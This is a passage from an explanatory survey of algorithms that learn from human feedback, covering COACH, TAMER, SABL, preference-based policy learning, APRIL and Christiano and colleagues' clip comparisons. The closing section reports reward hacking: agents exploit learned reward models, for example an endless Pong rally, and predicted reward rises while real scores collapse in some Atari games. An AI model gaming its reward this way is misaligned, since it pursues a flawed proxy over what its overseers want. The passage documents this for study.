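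MacGlashan and colleagues show that COACH converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change can improve, if the average feedback for each action equals Q(s, a) − v(s). The agent must also draw its actions at random from its policy and learn from states in the proportions d(s). Since v(s) can be any number, a trainer who is equally harsh about every action in a state does no harm on average. The excess harshness in the alright group may therefore not matter. The differences in feedback between actions in the same state must still be right, but the dog experiment could not test them because it compared feedback on only one action.

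To give exact advantages, a trainer would need to see the agent's action probabilities. In practice, people have to guess those probabilities from what the agent does.

In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) studied COACH under three kinds of feedback: the immediate reward for a step, policy feedback (1 if the action is the one the trainer wants, 0 if not) and advantage. The original argument for advantage feedback holds, but with reward or policy feedback COACH can settle on a poor policy because it omits the discount factor γ.

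In their example, going right from the starting state earns 10 at once, while going left earns 4 and then 10. Going left is worth 4 + 10γ, so it is better only if γ is above 0.6. COACH behaves as if γ were 1, so it goes left whatever the actual value of γ.

Shah and colleagues' variant, E-COACH, multiplies the update at step t of an episode by γᵗ and does not decay the trace. They prove that it converges for all three kinds of feedback, although possibly to a local optimum or a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the policy is not even locally best. With advantage feedback, the long trace adds noise to the credit for earlier actions but no bias, because the expected advantage of every later action is zero under the current policy.

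The proofs assume a consistent trainer, and the proof for policy feedback sums the trainer's verdicts over infinitely many steps. It does not remove the positive circuits problem, which returns if reaching the goal ends the attempt.

### Tests on a grid and on a robot

MacGlashan and colleagues compared COACH with TAMER and Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns action-values from rewards. They ran each combination 99 times in a larger version of the dog's grid, with a program supplying the feedback.

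| Feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward: +5 at the goal, −1 on forbidden squares | Learned well | Could fail to learn | Poor with λ = 0, reasonable with λ = 0.9 |
| The same, and +1 for each correct action | Went round in circuits | Best | Slightly worse than TAMER |
| Advantage under the current policy | Mostly floundered; 14% of runs did badly even after 100 episodes | Very poor at first; 29% of runs never improved | Best |

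Each algorithm did best with the feedback it was built for, and COACH handled the other kinds best. However, the test used a simplified version of TAMER. Its stated update adds α × f to an action's score without subtracting the current prediction, so these figures are weaker evidence about Knox and Stone's algorithm.

For the robot study, they used a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. It chose one of five actions (forwards, backwards, turn either way or do nothing) every 33 milliseconds, and the trainer gave +1, +4 or −1 with a Nintendo Wii controller. The trainer taught it five behaviours involving a pink ball and a cylinder:

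- approach the ball when it is far away and back off when it is near
- turn away from a distant ball and back off from a near one
- follow the ball
- go back and forth between the ball and the cylinder
- go to the cylinder.

COACH learned each behaviour in under two minutes. TAMER learned the first three but not the last two, which the trainer built up from simpler parts. For example, to teach the robot to go to the cylinder, the trainer first taught it to follow the ball, then used the ball to lead it to the cylinder and pressed the +4 button. After that, the robot went to the cylinder without the ball. TAMER failed at this because it had no way to reinforce such a long series of actions.

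TAMER also tended to forget learned behaviour, and MacGlashan and colleagues set up a case that showed why. The robot had to stay still whenever it saw the ball and drive forwards if it saw only the cylinder. They used many quick presses for praise to teach it to stay, then taught it to drive towards the cylinder. When it saw both objects, it correctly stayed, but after they praised it once for this, it drove forwards.

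Suppose TAMER predicts feedback of 5 for staying and 3 for driving. A single press for staying counts as 1, so it lowers that prediction toward 1. If the prediction falls below 3, the robot drives. In COACH, any positive feedback makes the action more likely.

This is a weakness of treating praise as an exact target, but the robot study is a demonstration rather than a fair comparison. The trainer was one of the authors and used strategies that suit COACH, such as fading praise. The robot study also did not exactly meet the conditions of the convergence result, because three buttons can only roughly convey an advantage.

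### Deep COACH

The TurtleBot relied on hand-built image features. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) replaced them with a neural network and trained agents in the video game Minecraft. As in Deep TAMER, the feedback had to train only a small network on top of one already trained to compress the screen images.

They also stored the feedback for reuse, in windows of up to ten steps that each end with a signal from the trainer. Because the agent's policy may have changed since, they weighted each stored action by its current probability divided by its probability when it was taken. Finally, they added a strong bonus for keeping the action probabilities close to equal, so that a few signals are enough to change which action is most likely and the trainer soon sees an effect.

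The agents learned to walk to a gold block and to patrol the edge of a room clockwise. Each task took 10 to 15 minutes and fewer than 100 feedback signals. Deep TAMER also learned to reach the block, but it stopped often while patrolling and sometimes permanently forgot what it had learned. The original COACH, applied to the same compressed screens, sometimes gave one action such a high probability that no amount of feedback could change its behaviour.

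Two of the authors acted as trainers, so these results show what an expert can do. There were five runs on one task and three on the other. Feedback declined as the agents improved, as the advantage theory predicts. However, most of the early feedback was criticism, whereas nearly all of Knox and Stone's trainers gave more praise than criticism.

Reusing feedback also fits poorly with the theory. Praise for a mediocre action was right for the agent's policy at the time, but the agent may replay that praise after learning something better. The weights correct for changes in the action's probability but don't update the praise itself. Arumugam and colleagues report that updates from stored feedback occasionally made a trained agent cut across the room, and outdated praise may be one reason. The theory also requires random choices, but their agent always took its most probable action so that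 the trainer could follow its behaviour.

### Feedback as evidence about the right action

Another way to avoid treating feedback as reward is to assume that a trainer who presses "good" is simply telling the agent that the action was right. In two virtual animal-training experiments, *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (2015) found that people's feedback was better explained as a comment on the action than as a reward for the learner to maximise. The title of a paper by Ho, Cushman and colleagues states their conclusion: *People teach with rewards and punishments as communication, not reinforcements*. These results count against methods like Cobot's, but they are compatible with both COACH and the assumption that feedback tells the agent whether an action was right.

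*Policy Shaping*, by Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, introduces Advise, a method that counts "right" and "wrong" verdicts on the agent's actions. The agent also learns from the game's reward, and it multiplies together the action probabilities from the two sources. In small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger, Advise beat three other ways of adding feedback when every action received a correct verdict. When half the actions received verdicts and 80% of those verdicts were correct, it beat all three in Frogger but scored below two of them in Pac-Man. A program gave all the verdicts, following the model of feedback that Advise assumes, so the experiments show that Advise can use such feedback but not that people give it.

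Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, did test people. Their algorithm, SABL (strategy-aware Bayesian learning), assumes that a trainer first decides whether the action was right, with a probability of error ε. The trainer then says nothing with probability μ⁺ if the action seemed right and μ⁻ if it seemed wrong, and otherwise rewards or punishes it. This makes silence informative:

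P(silence | right action) = (1 − ε)μ⁺ + εμ⁻

P(silence | wrong action) = εμ⁺ + (1 − ε)μ⁻

A trainer with μ⁺ = 0.1, μ⁻ = 0.9 and ε = 0.05 usually rewards right actions and ignores wrong ones. Silence from this trainer has a probability of 0.14 after a right action and 0.86 after a wrong one, so it is strong evidence of a mistake. From a trainer who mostly punishes, silence would be evidence of success. A second version, I-SABL, infers the trainer's habits from situations where it has already learned the right action.

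Volunteers taught a virtual dog to chase off rats that came from different sides of the screen. The trainer mainly rewarded in 125 of 227 sessions, used both reward and punishment in 93, and mainly punished in only 6. Many volunteers came from dog-training groups, and trainers on Mechanical Turk mostly used both reward and punishment. SABL learned the whole task in 53% of its sessions, compared with 17% and 19% for two algorithms that treated feedback as numbers and averaged it. SABL did not use silence in this comparison, so its lead came from treating feedback as judgments of right or wrong. In a further study, I-SABL, which did use silence, needed significantly fewer steps than SABL to learn the whole task.

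This is stronger evidence from ordinary trainers than COACH has. But the dog's choice had no effect on what came next, and each rat had only one right response, so the task had no middling actions, which are where the two readings disagree. In the example with three actions, SABL or Advise would treat early praise for the middle action as evidence that it was best. The trainer could correct this later, but old feedback would still count as much as new. The virtual dog's roundabout route was a middling action, and people's feedback on it changed sign with the dog's history. A right-or-wrong model can explain these changes only as error, even though they were systematic.

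None of these studies compared COACH with SABL or Advise using the same trainers. Reading feedback as right or wrong seems better where each situation has one correct action and trainers are often silent. COACH suits a trainer who leads the agent through a series of improvements. In either case, the algorithm has to infer the trainer's standard. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that a pairwise comparison makes the standard explicit, since the trainer judges one visible behaviour against another, but that each comparison carries relatively little information.

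## Preference-based policy learning: ranking whole behaviours

A person who watches two complete attempts and picks the better one provides a single bit of information. People tire of watching robots, so a method that learns from such comparisons must work with few of them. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011) aimed for a few dozen to a couple of hundred comparisons in *Preference-Based Policy Learning*.

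Akrour and colleagues wanted to train robot swarms, in which many small and possibly unreliable robots work together. They compare the problem to designing an ant's behaviour so that the colony completes a task. An engineer knows what the swarm should achieve but not what each robot should do, and so can't specify the task in the usual ways, by writing a reward for the single robot or demonstrating its behaviour. A simulator doesn't help much either, since the computation it needs grows faster than the size of the swarm, and real robots differ from one another because of manufacturing tolerances. But an expert can still watch two behaviours and say which is better.

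### Demonstrate, rank, fit, search

Preference-based policy learning (PPL) repeats four steps:

1. The robot runs a candidate policy for a fixed time while the expert watches.
2. The expert ranks this behaviour against the earlier ones.
3. The algorithm fits a *return estimate* J, a function that scores whole behaviours in agreement with the ranking.
4. The robot tries out new policies without the expert, scores them with J plus a bonus for being different, and demonstrates the best one next.

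Because the expert in PPL judges whole attempts, the learner must infer what in each attempt the expert liked, rather than which action a key press referred to, as in TAMER and COACH.

PPL predicts the ranking from what the robot senses and does while running a policy, rather than from the policy's weights. Each policy was a small neural network with 121 weights, and even a tiny change in these weights can make the robot turn left instead of right at an obstacle and end up somewhere else entirely.

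At every time step, the robot records ten numbers, from eight infrared sensors and two motors. The first record becomes the centre of a cluster. A later record starts a new cluster if it differs from every existing centre by more than a threshold ε in at least one of the ten numbers. The description μ lists the share of time the robot spent near each centre. For example, a robot that spent 60% of its time in open space, 30% beside a wall and 10% turning might have μ = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). Nobody has to interpret the clusters. If a later policy leads to a new cluster, the descriptions of earlier policies get a zero for it.

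This gave fewer than 1,000 clusters in the experiments, but the number grows exponentially as ε shrinks, and Akrour and colleagues consider this growth the main limitation. The description also discards the order of events, so a robot that visits one room and then another gets the same description as one that visits them in reverse.

### From a ranking to a score

The return estimate is a weighted sum, J(μ) = w · μ. To find the weights w, the algorithm minimises

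½‖w‖² + C Σ ξᵢⱼ

subject to w · μᵢ − w · μⱼ ≥ 1 − ξᵢⱼ and ξᵢⱼ ≥ 0 for every pair in which the expert ranked behaviour i above behaviour j. The better behaviour should score at least 1 more than the worse one. If it doesn't, ξᵢⱼ measures the shortfall, and C sets the penalty for it. Among the weights that satisfy the ranking, the first term favours the smallest. As with Ng and Russell's margin, demanding a gap rules out the empty solution in which everything scores the same.

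Akrour and colleagues solve this by hand for RiverSwim, a standard test problem in which the agent starts at the left end of a row of N states and must reach the right end. The agent moves right until it reaches a state where its policy is to go left, so all that matters is how far it gets. The description of a behaviour is simpler here, with a 1 for each state the agent reaches and a 0 for the rest.

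Suppose the expert has ranked three policies that reach states 2, 5 and 9. The first two differ only in states 3, 4 and 5, so the weights of those states must add up to at least 1. The sum of squares is smallest if they share this equally, so each gets 1/3. In the same way, states 6 to 9 get 1/4 each. States 1 and 2 get zero because all three policies reach them, and states beyond 9 get zero because none does. A policy that reaches state 7 then scores

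3 × 1/3 + 2 × 1/4 = 1.5,

which correctly places it between the policy that reaches state 5, with a score of 1, and the one that reaches state 9, with a score of 2. The expert never saw this policy.

However, a policy that reaches state 12 also scores only 2, the same as one that stops at 9. The estimate gives no credit for progress beyond what the expert has seen, so the search needs another reason to go there. PPL picks the policy that maximises

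F(μ) = J(μ) + αE(μ),

where E(μ) is the difference between the new behaviour and the most similar one already shown. For two behaviours, let a be the number of clusters that only the first visits, b the number that only the second visits, and c the number that both visit. The difference is then

Δ = (a + b − c) / √((a + c)(b + c)).

It is −1 for two behaviours that visit the same clusters and rises as they share fewer. In the example, with α = 1:

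| The policy reaches | J | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 7 | 1.5 | −0.63 | 0.87 |
| State 9 (already shown) | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| State 10 | 2 | −0.84 | 1.16 |
| State 12 | 2 | −0.58 | 1.42 |

Policies that go further now score higher in the search. If α were above about 2.3, state 7 would score higher than state 10 merely because state 7 is less like anything shown before. PPL raises α after a new policy succeeds and lowers it after failures.

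Akrour and colleagues prove that this works in RiverSwim. Randomly changing the best policy so far produces a policy that goes exactly one state further with a probability of at least 1/(eN), or about 1.8% for 20 states, and PPL then selects that policy if α is small enough. RiverSwim suits the method unusually well because every new state is progress, and the proof also assumes that the expert makes no mistakes.

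### A maze and a pair of robots

Akrour and colleagues experimented with simulated robots whose sensors reach only 6 centimetres. In the first robot task, a robot had to cross a maze in which all places far from a wall look the same to it. They compared PPL with "Expert-Only", which runs the same search but uses the expert's true preferences instead of the return estimate. On average over 41 runs, PPL reached the goal after 39 demonstrations and Expert-Only after 140.

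In the second task, also with 41 runs, two robots with the same policy had to explore an arena while staying close together. Most policies let them drift apart. PPL was about ten times as fast as Expert-Only. Novelty search, which looks only for unfamiliar behaviour, did worse than Expert-Only in both tasks. On a 4 × 4 grid, however, it found the best policy after about 20 demonstrations, compared with 30 for PPL, so exploring without a goal seems to work only when the search space is small.

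The description of behaviour was essential. When the algorithm predicted the ranking from the network's weights instead, it learned very little in the maze and did no better than Expert-Only.

The "expert" in these experiments was a program, so the results are weaker evidence about learning from people than the word suggests. The program gave all the preferences by comparing, for instance, how close each robot had come to the goal, without the mistakes a tired or confused person might make. The method is meant for settings without a simulator, but every experiment used one. PPL also saves the expert's time by using more of the robot's. In the maze, the robot tried about 70 policies by itself between one demonstration and the next, so 39 demonstrations took around 2,700 unsupervised runs.

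### APRIL and the choice of what to show

PPL's bonus favours unfamiliar behaviours, even when the expert's opinion of them would not be useful. In *APRIL* (2012), Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag replaced the bonus with an estimate of how much the expert's next answer will help. The expert now compares each new behaviour only with the best one so far.

After a few rankings, many different weight vectors w still agree with everything the expert has said. PPL picks one of them. APRIL takes them all into account and scores a candidate behaviour u by its *expected utility of selection*:

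EUS(u) = the average, over all w that fit the rankings, of max(w · u, w · u*),

where u* is the best behaviour so far. The maximum is there because the expert will keep whichever of the two is better.

Suppose u* scores 1 under every remaining w. Candidate A is a safe improvement that scores 1.1 under all of them. Candidate B scores 2 under half of them and 0 under the other half, so its average score is 1. But if B turns out to be worse than u*, the robot still has u*, so B's expected utility of selection is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5. APRIL would show B, because the expected utility of selection for A is 1.1.

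Averaging over all possible weights takes too much computation when there are hundreds of clusters. APRIL instead solves the ranking problem twice, once as if the expert had preferred the new behaviour and once as if not. This gives two weight vectors, w⁺ and w⁻. It then uses

w⁺ · u / F⁺ + w⁻ · u* / F⁻,

where F⁺ and F⁻ are the minimised values of the ranking objective. A large value means that the supposed answer is hard to reconcile with the earlier ones, so APRIL treats it as less likely.

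Akrour and colleagues compared APRIL with IRL on two problems, with 101 runs each and a program again in place of the expert. In mountain car, the program preferred the attempt that reached the top soonest or came closest to it. IRL, which started from an expert demonstration, found the best policy after 7 rounds on average. APRIL, which instead got a one-bit answer from the program each round, caught up after 15. In a simulated cancer treatment, the policy set the dose of a drug for 12 months, and the program preferred the lower sum of tumour size and toxicity at the end. IRL took only two rounds on this problem, and APRIL again caught up after 15.

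The study did not run PPL on these problems, so it doesn't show how much of this was due to the choice of questions. The evidence for the selection rule itself comes from an artificial ranking problem, where it outperformed random choice by a margin that shrank as the number of dimensions rose from 10 to 100.

Akrour and colleagues draw three contrasts with IRL:

| | IRL | PPL and APRIL |
|---|---|---|
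| What the expert gives | A demonstration that is better than anything the agent can yet do | One bit per attempt by the agent: better than the best so far, or not |
| How the system finds the next policy | It solves a reinforcement learning problem, using a model of the environment | It searches among policies directly |
| How the system describes behaviour | By features that a designer chose, such as speed or collisions | By clusters of the robot's own readings |

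Otherwise PPL and APRIL follow the same loop as IRL, fitting weights and then finding a policy that scores well on them.

### Ranking the actions in a state

Cheng and colleagues presented *preference-based policy iteration*, which ranks the actions available in a state, at the same conference where Akrour and colleagues presented PPL. Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues published an extended version, *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They object that the numbers used as ordinary rewards are often arbitrary. For example, an earlier study of cancer treatment assigned −60 to a patient's death.

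The method works as follows:

1. Take a sample of states.
2. In each state, simulate taking action a and following the current policy from then on. Do the same for action b, and repeat both several times.
3. If the outcomes after a are significantly better, record that a beats b in this state.
4. For each pair of actions, train a classifier to predict which one wins in a given state. The classifiers vote, and the new policy takes the action with the most votes.
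5. Repeat with the new policy.

Every simulation continues with the current policy, so the comparison is between action-values under that policy. As with the feedback in COACH, the result can change as the policy improves.

An older form of this method could use a sampled state only if one action beat all the others, which seldom happens when many actions are similar. In a pole-balancing task with nine possible forces, the older form could use 27% of the sampled states and the preference-based form 78%. For mountain car, the figures were 15% and 54%. The older form's success rate fell as the number of actions grew, while the preference-based form's stayed about the same. The preferences in these two tasks came from ordinary numerical rewards, so the gain came from using the data better, not from human judgement.

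The cancer example used no such rewards. Fürnkranz and colleagues preferred a treatment if the patient survived it and died under the other. If the patient survived both, they preferred a treatment only if it was at least as good on both peak toxicity and final tumour size. Otherwise the two were incomparable, and the algorithm learned nothing from the pair. On 200 simulated patients, the learned policy had a significantly lower death rate than giving everybody the same dose throughout or choosing doses at random.

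This approach needs a simulator that can restart from any state, which swarm engineers lack. It also needs many comparisons. With four doses there are six pairs of actions, and the study ran ten comparisons for each pair, so a single state took 60. A fixed rule can supply these, but a doctor could not supply 60 for each of hundreds of states.

### Short pairs from the same starting point

In 2012, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli objected in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* that PPL makes the expert judge long attempts. They instead showed the expert two short trajectories, usually ten steps long, that began in the same state, and asked which was more like the desired behaviour.

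They assume that the expert has a target policy in mind. Let d(ξ) be the average distance between a trajectory ξ and what the target policy would have done from the same start. The probability that the expert prefers ξ₁ to ξ₂ is then

Φ((d(ξ₂) − d(ξ₁)) / σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ sets how often the expert errs. If both are equally far from the target, the probability is 50%. If ξ₁ is closer by one σ, it is 84%. From the answers, the algorithm computes a probability distribution over target policies, and it never estimates a reward. One weakness is that it measures quality by resemblance. If the target policy passes an obstacle on the left, an equally good route on the right counts as a mistake.

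Wilson and colleagues tried two ways of choosing questions for the expert. The first draws two policies from the current distribution, runs both from a random starting state, and shows the expert the trajectories if they differ enough. The second generates many candidate pairs and picks the one whose answer would change the distribution most on average. This second method usually did slightly better but took about ten times as much computation.

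In mountain car, 50 questions chosen in the second way did as well as more than 500 random ones. Random questions often showed nearly identical trajectories and so taught the learner little. But in two of the four tasks, choosing the questions hardly helped. One was so easy that 25 random questions were enough. In the other, balancing a bicycle, starting states close to balance made good and bad policies easy to tell apart. A program generated the answers using the same model of the expert that the learner assumed, which is the most favourable case.

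### When the expert makes mistakes

Real people err, especially when both behaviours are poor or both are good. Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues (2014), in *Programming by Feedback*, added a model of this to APRIL's approach. Let z be the true difference in score between two behaviours. If it is larger than some threshold δ, the person always picks the better one. Below δ, the chance of a correct answer falls in a straight line to 50% at z = 0. The system doesn't know δ, so it assumes that any value from 0 to M is equally likely and averages over them. For z between 0 and M, the probability of a correct answer comes to

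½ + (z / 2M) × (1 + ln(M / z)).

With M = 1, this probability is 67% for a difference of 0.1 and 92% for a difference of 0.5. One wrong answer therefore lowers the probability of the true weights without ruling them out.

The system needed two answers on average to keep a pole balanced, compared with about 15 for Wilson and colleagues' method, and 15 to balance a bicycle, compared with about 20. But it also used other information, such as a model of the pole's physics that it first built from 33,000 random transitions.

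In a small grid world, Akrour and colleagues varied both how reliable the simulated user was and how reliable the system assumed the user to be. When the system underestimated the user's reliability, the same user made more mistakes, because the system learned more slowly and so kept showing poor behaviours, which are hard to compare.

In one small test with real people, described in *Interactive Robot Education*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag trained a small wheeled robot to drive to another robot, touching its front sensors for "better" and its back sensors for "worse". In all five runs, the robot learned to reach the goal within five judgements. In one run, the person mistakenly preferred a worse attempt at the third judgement, which misled the robot, but it recovered one judgement later. The researchers had defined the 16 states and five actions by hand, so the robot had little left to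 learn, and they knew the algorithm well.

### What later work kept

Researchers still fit a score to comparisons and train a policy on that score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) credits this approach to APRIL and *Programming by Feedback*, and follows Wilson and colleagues in asking people to compare short clips instead of whole attempts. Neural networks have replaced the clusters of sensor readings. Researchers also still learn policies from preferences without a reward. Akrour (2024), in *Programming Markovian Policies by Human Feedback*, puts preference-based policy iteration in the same family as direct preference optimisation, a method for training language models.

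Choosing questions carefully became less common. APRIL designs a new policy for each question, which is too slow when training a policy takes hours. Deep learning methods usually pick pairs from behaviour they have already stored. Akrour says these methods need 500 or more comparisons, orders of magnitude more than the older methods. But the older methods solved much smaller problems, mostly with simulated users, so the choice of questions explains only part of the difference.

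Recent work has returned to the problem of choosing what to ask. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) makes it practical to compute, for a neural reward model, which answer would give the most information. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), a robot chooses questions by the same principle and also models which features the person will pay attention to. *Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences* (2026) is the closest to PPL. Its selection rule adds the diversity of the trajectories to the uncertainty about the answer, and it performs better than random choice. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) first collects a batch of pairs and then selects the most informative, so that several people can answer at once. For language models, the review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes methods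 that choose which person to ask as well as what to ask.

These methods differ in which pairs they ask people to compare. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) selects pairs of chatbot answers that are nearly tied, because the model is least sure about them. Wilson and colleagues avoided pairs that were hard to tell apart, since people answer those badly. The two aims are partly compatible, because two behaviours can have nearly the same score and still look very different. For example, a fast, jerky robot and a slow, smooth one may be almost tied, but a person can easily see the difference, and their choice shows how much speed matters compared with smoothness.

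## Comparing short clips to train deep networks

An agent that learns an Atari video game from the screen may need thousands of hours of play, far more than a trainer could watch. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind made preference learning work at this scale with three changes. People compared clips of one to two seconds instead of whole attempts. A neural network replaced the weighted sum of features as the reward model. People also kept comparing clips while the agent trained, so that the reward model could be updated to cover new behaviour.

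People can compare short clips quickly. Christiano and colleagues collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as APRIL and *Programming by Feedback*, but used less than ten times as much human time. They also let the two clips begin in different states, unlike Wilson and colleagues, because nobody can put a complicated game or robot into any state they choose.

### Three processes at once

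The system runs three processes side by side, and none of them waits for the others:

1. The agent acts, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy to collect as much predicted reward as possible.
2. The system takes pairs of clips from the agent's behaviour and shows them to a person, who answers that the left or the right one is better, that they tie, or "can't tell".
3. Supervised learning fits the reward model to the answers collected so far.

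Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) write in *Learning through human feedback* that a person reviews about 0.1% of the agent's behaviour and the reward model scores the rest.

The rate of comparisons is highest at the start of training. In the robot tasks, a quarter of the comparisons showed an untrained policy moving at random, and the rate fell as training continued. For Atari, the reward model trained on only the latest 3,000 comparisons, so that new kinds of behaviour had enough weight.

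Most of the people were contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. They were instructed to choose the clip "in which better things happen", judging only the events they could see and ignoring how the agent had got into its situation or how many lives it had left. Otherwise, when two clips started in different states, an agent in a good position might win the comparison without doing anything. Before judging an Atari game, the contractors played it for five minutes.

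### The Bradley-Terry model

The reward model has to turn choices between clips into a number for each step. Christiano and colleagues did this with the *Bradley-Terry model*, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each option a score and converts the difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers the first option. In chess, the difference between two players' ratings similarly gives the probability that one beats the other.

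Here the score of a clip is the sum of the rewards that the model predicts for its steps. If the two clips have sums R₁ and R₂, then

P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

For sums of 3 and 2, this is 20.1 / (20.1 + 7.4) = 0.73. Only the difference matters, so sums of 103 and 102 would give the same answer. Equal sums give 0.5.

The formula implies that people almost never choose the worse clip if the difference is large enough. In reality they sometimes press the wrong key, however obvious the answer. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which changes the probability in the example to

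0.9 × 0.73 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.71.

Training adjusts the network to make the actual answers as probable as possible. More precisely, it minimises the sum over all comparisons of

loss = −μ₁ ln P(clip 1 preferred) − μ₂ ln P(clip 2 preferred),

where μ₁ and μ₂ are 1 and 0 if the person chose clip 1, 0 and 1 if they chose clip 2, and 0.5 each for a tie. The system discards pairs marked "can't tell". In the example, the loss is 0.35 if the person chooses clip 1 and 1.23 if they choose clip 2. A surprising answer therefore pushes the predicted rewards harder. The assumption about random answers limits this push. If the sums differed by 10 and the person chose the worse clip, the loss would be 10 under the plain formula but only 3 with the 10% included, so one slip of the finger does less damage.

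People label which clip they prefer, but not which moment in it was good. The network gives similar screens similar rewards, so a screen that often appears in preferred clips ends up with a high reward. This assumes that people choose between clips based on the reward within each clip, which later researchers dispute.

Comparisons also remove part of the ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning. A constant reward explains any demonstration, but it predicts a 50% chance for every comparison and so fits people's choices badly. Comparisons cannot determine whether the same amount has been added to the reward at every step, because this raises the sums of two equally long clips equally. Such an addition is harmless if attempts cannot end early. Christiano and colleagues had removed early endings from all their tasks, though they did so because ending an attempt when the robot falls over reveals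 information about the goal.

### Asking where the models disagree

Christiano and colleagues trained an *ensemble* of three reward models, each on a different random sample of the answers. The agent's reward was the average of the models' normalised predictions.

The system also used the ensemble to choose which pairs of clips to show people. It drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed, ran each model on them, and selected the pairs on which the predictions varied most. For example, three models might give the first clip of one pair a 90%, 50% and 10% chance of winning, but all give the first clip of another pair a 50% chance. The average is 50% in both cases, but the first pair is more useful to show because the person's answer will reveal which of the models is wrong, whereas the second pair may be a tie.

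In some tasks, using the ensemble to choose pairs worked less well than choosing them at random. Christiano and colleagues called the rule a crude approximation and would have preferred to estimate the value of each answer, as APRIL does. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) found in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* that the ensemble's choices were no better than random ones and slowed updates of the reward model, so they went back to random pairs.

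### Robots, Atari games and a backflip

Christiano and colleagues first experimented on tasks that already had a reward function, which they hid from the agent and used to measure the result. People took 3 to 5 seconds per answer, so each task needed between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. For comparison, the experiments also used a program that always chose the clip with more true reward.

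The eight simulated robot tasks included making a one-legged robot hop forwards. With 700 answers from the program, the agents did nearly as well on average as agents that trained on the true reward, though less consistently. With 1,400, they did slightly better than the agents that trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward was easier to learn from because it gave some credit to behaviour that usually leads to reward later. Human answers ranged from half as useful as the program's to equally useful, except for a four-legged robot called Ant, where they were more useful. The contractors had been told to prefer clips in which Ant stood upright, and this turned out to be a good hint.

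Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, where people gave 5,500 answers per game. The program's answers brought agents close to ordinary reinforcement learning in BeamRider and Pong, but not in Breakout or Space Invaders. Human answers were usually about as good as the program's or slightly worse. In Q*bert, the agent trained by people never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, the agent trained by people beat the same algorithm trained on the game's score. An untrained agent rarely overtakes a car by chance, so it seldom scores, but people also rewarded progress towards overtaking.

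The results with human answers come from a single run per task, and one of the researchers gave the answers in two of the robot tasks. These results show that the method can work with people, but provide little evidence of how reliably it does.

The method is most useful for tasks without a reward function. Using about 900 comparisons, the researchers taught the one-legged robot to do backflips and land upright each time. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that this took less than an hour of a person's time, during which the robot gathered about 70 hours of simulated experience. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function for the backflip by hand, but it produced a less elegant backflip. With 800 comparisons they taught another robot to run on one leg, and with about 1,300 they taught an Enduro driver to stay level with other cars. The researchers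 supplied these comparisons themselves and judged the results by eye.

Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 answers cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, while the computing for one Atari agent cost about $25. Making the questions much more efficient would therefore have saved little money, which may help explain why a better rule for choosing them was not urgent.

### Scores in place of comparisons, frames in place of clips

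To find out which parts of the method mattered, Christiano and colleagues changed them one at a time, with the program giving the answers.

In one test, the reward model was trained to predict the true total reward of each clip instead of learning from comparisons. This worked much worse on the robot tasks, even though a number contains more information than a comparison. The likely reason is that the rewards varied greatly in size, which makes them hard to fit. In the Atari games, where rewards counted only as positive, negative or zero, neither form of feedback was consistently better.

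However, the program's numbers were perfectly accurate, unlike people's. Christiano and colleagues had chosen comparisons mainly because people found it much easier to be consistent when comparing clips than when scoring them, so the test probably understates the advantage of comparisons. Models that judge robot behaviour show a similar pattern. In *TrustRoboReward* (2026), a model's judgements correlated with people's at 0.55 when it compared two attempts and at 0.42 when it scored one at a time.

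A second test used single frames from the robot tasks instead of clips, and the agents did much worse with the same number of answers. Longer clips gave more information per answer but less per frame. People needed a moment to understand even a short clip, and beyond a certain length, the time they took grew in proportion to the clip's length. Christiano and colleagues aimed for the shortest clips in that range, so that people did not spend most of their time working out what was going on.

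### What happens when the labelling stops

In the most important test, the reward model received all its answers at the start of training. The agents did badly, and some behaved bizarrely. In Pong, where each player tries to hit a ball past the other, one agent learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, so it kept the ball going back and forth in the same pattern, apparently for ever.

This is reward hacking of a learned reward. Early clips show an agent that plays badly, so the reward model learns only part of what people want. As Leike and colleagues explain, the agent then keeps exploring and reaches situations that no one has judged, where the model has to extrapolate. Sometimes the model predicts too high a reward, and the agent seeks out those situations. If people are still comparing clips, they soon see the endless rally and prefer other clips to it.

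Ibarz and colleagues showed that even a well-trained reward model has this weakness. They took reward models from successful runs on nine Atari games, froze them and trained new agents from scratch. The new agents did not do significantly better than the originals in any game, even though starting with a finished reward model should have made learning easier. They did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the predicted reward kept rising while the real score collapsed. Each reward model had learned from 6,800 comparisons, all answered by a program that made no mistakes, so human error was not the cause.

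A reward model may therefore judge the behaviour of the agent trained alongside it accurately and still fail for another agent that explores differently. This weakens one argument for learning a reward function, that it can be reused to train a different agent. When people or programs kept giving feedback during training, Ibarz and colleagues saw scores drop temporarily but found no lasting reward hacking.

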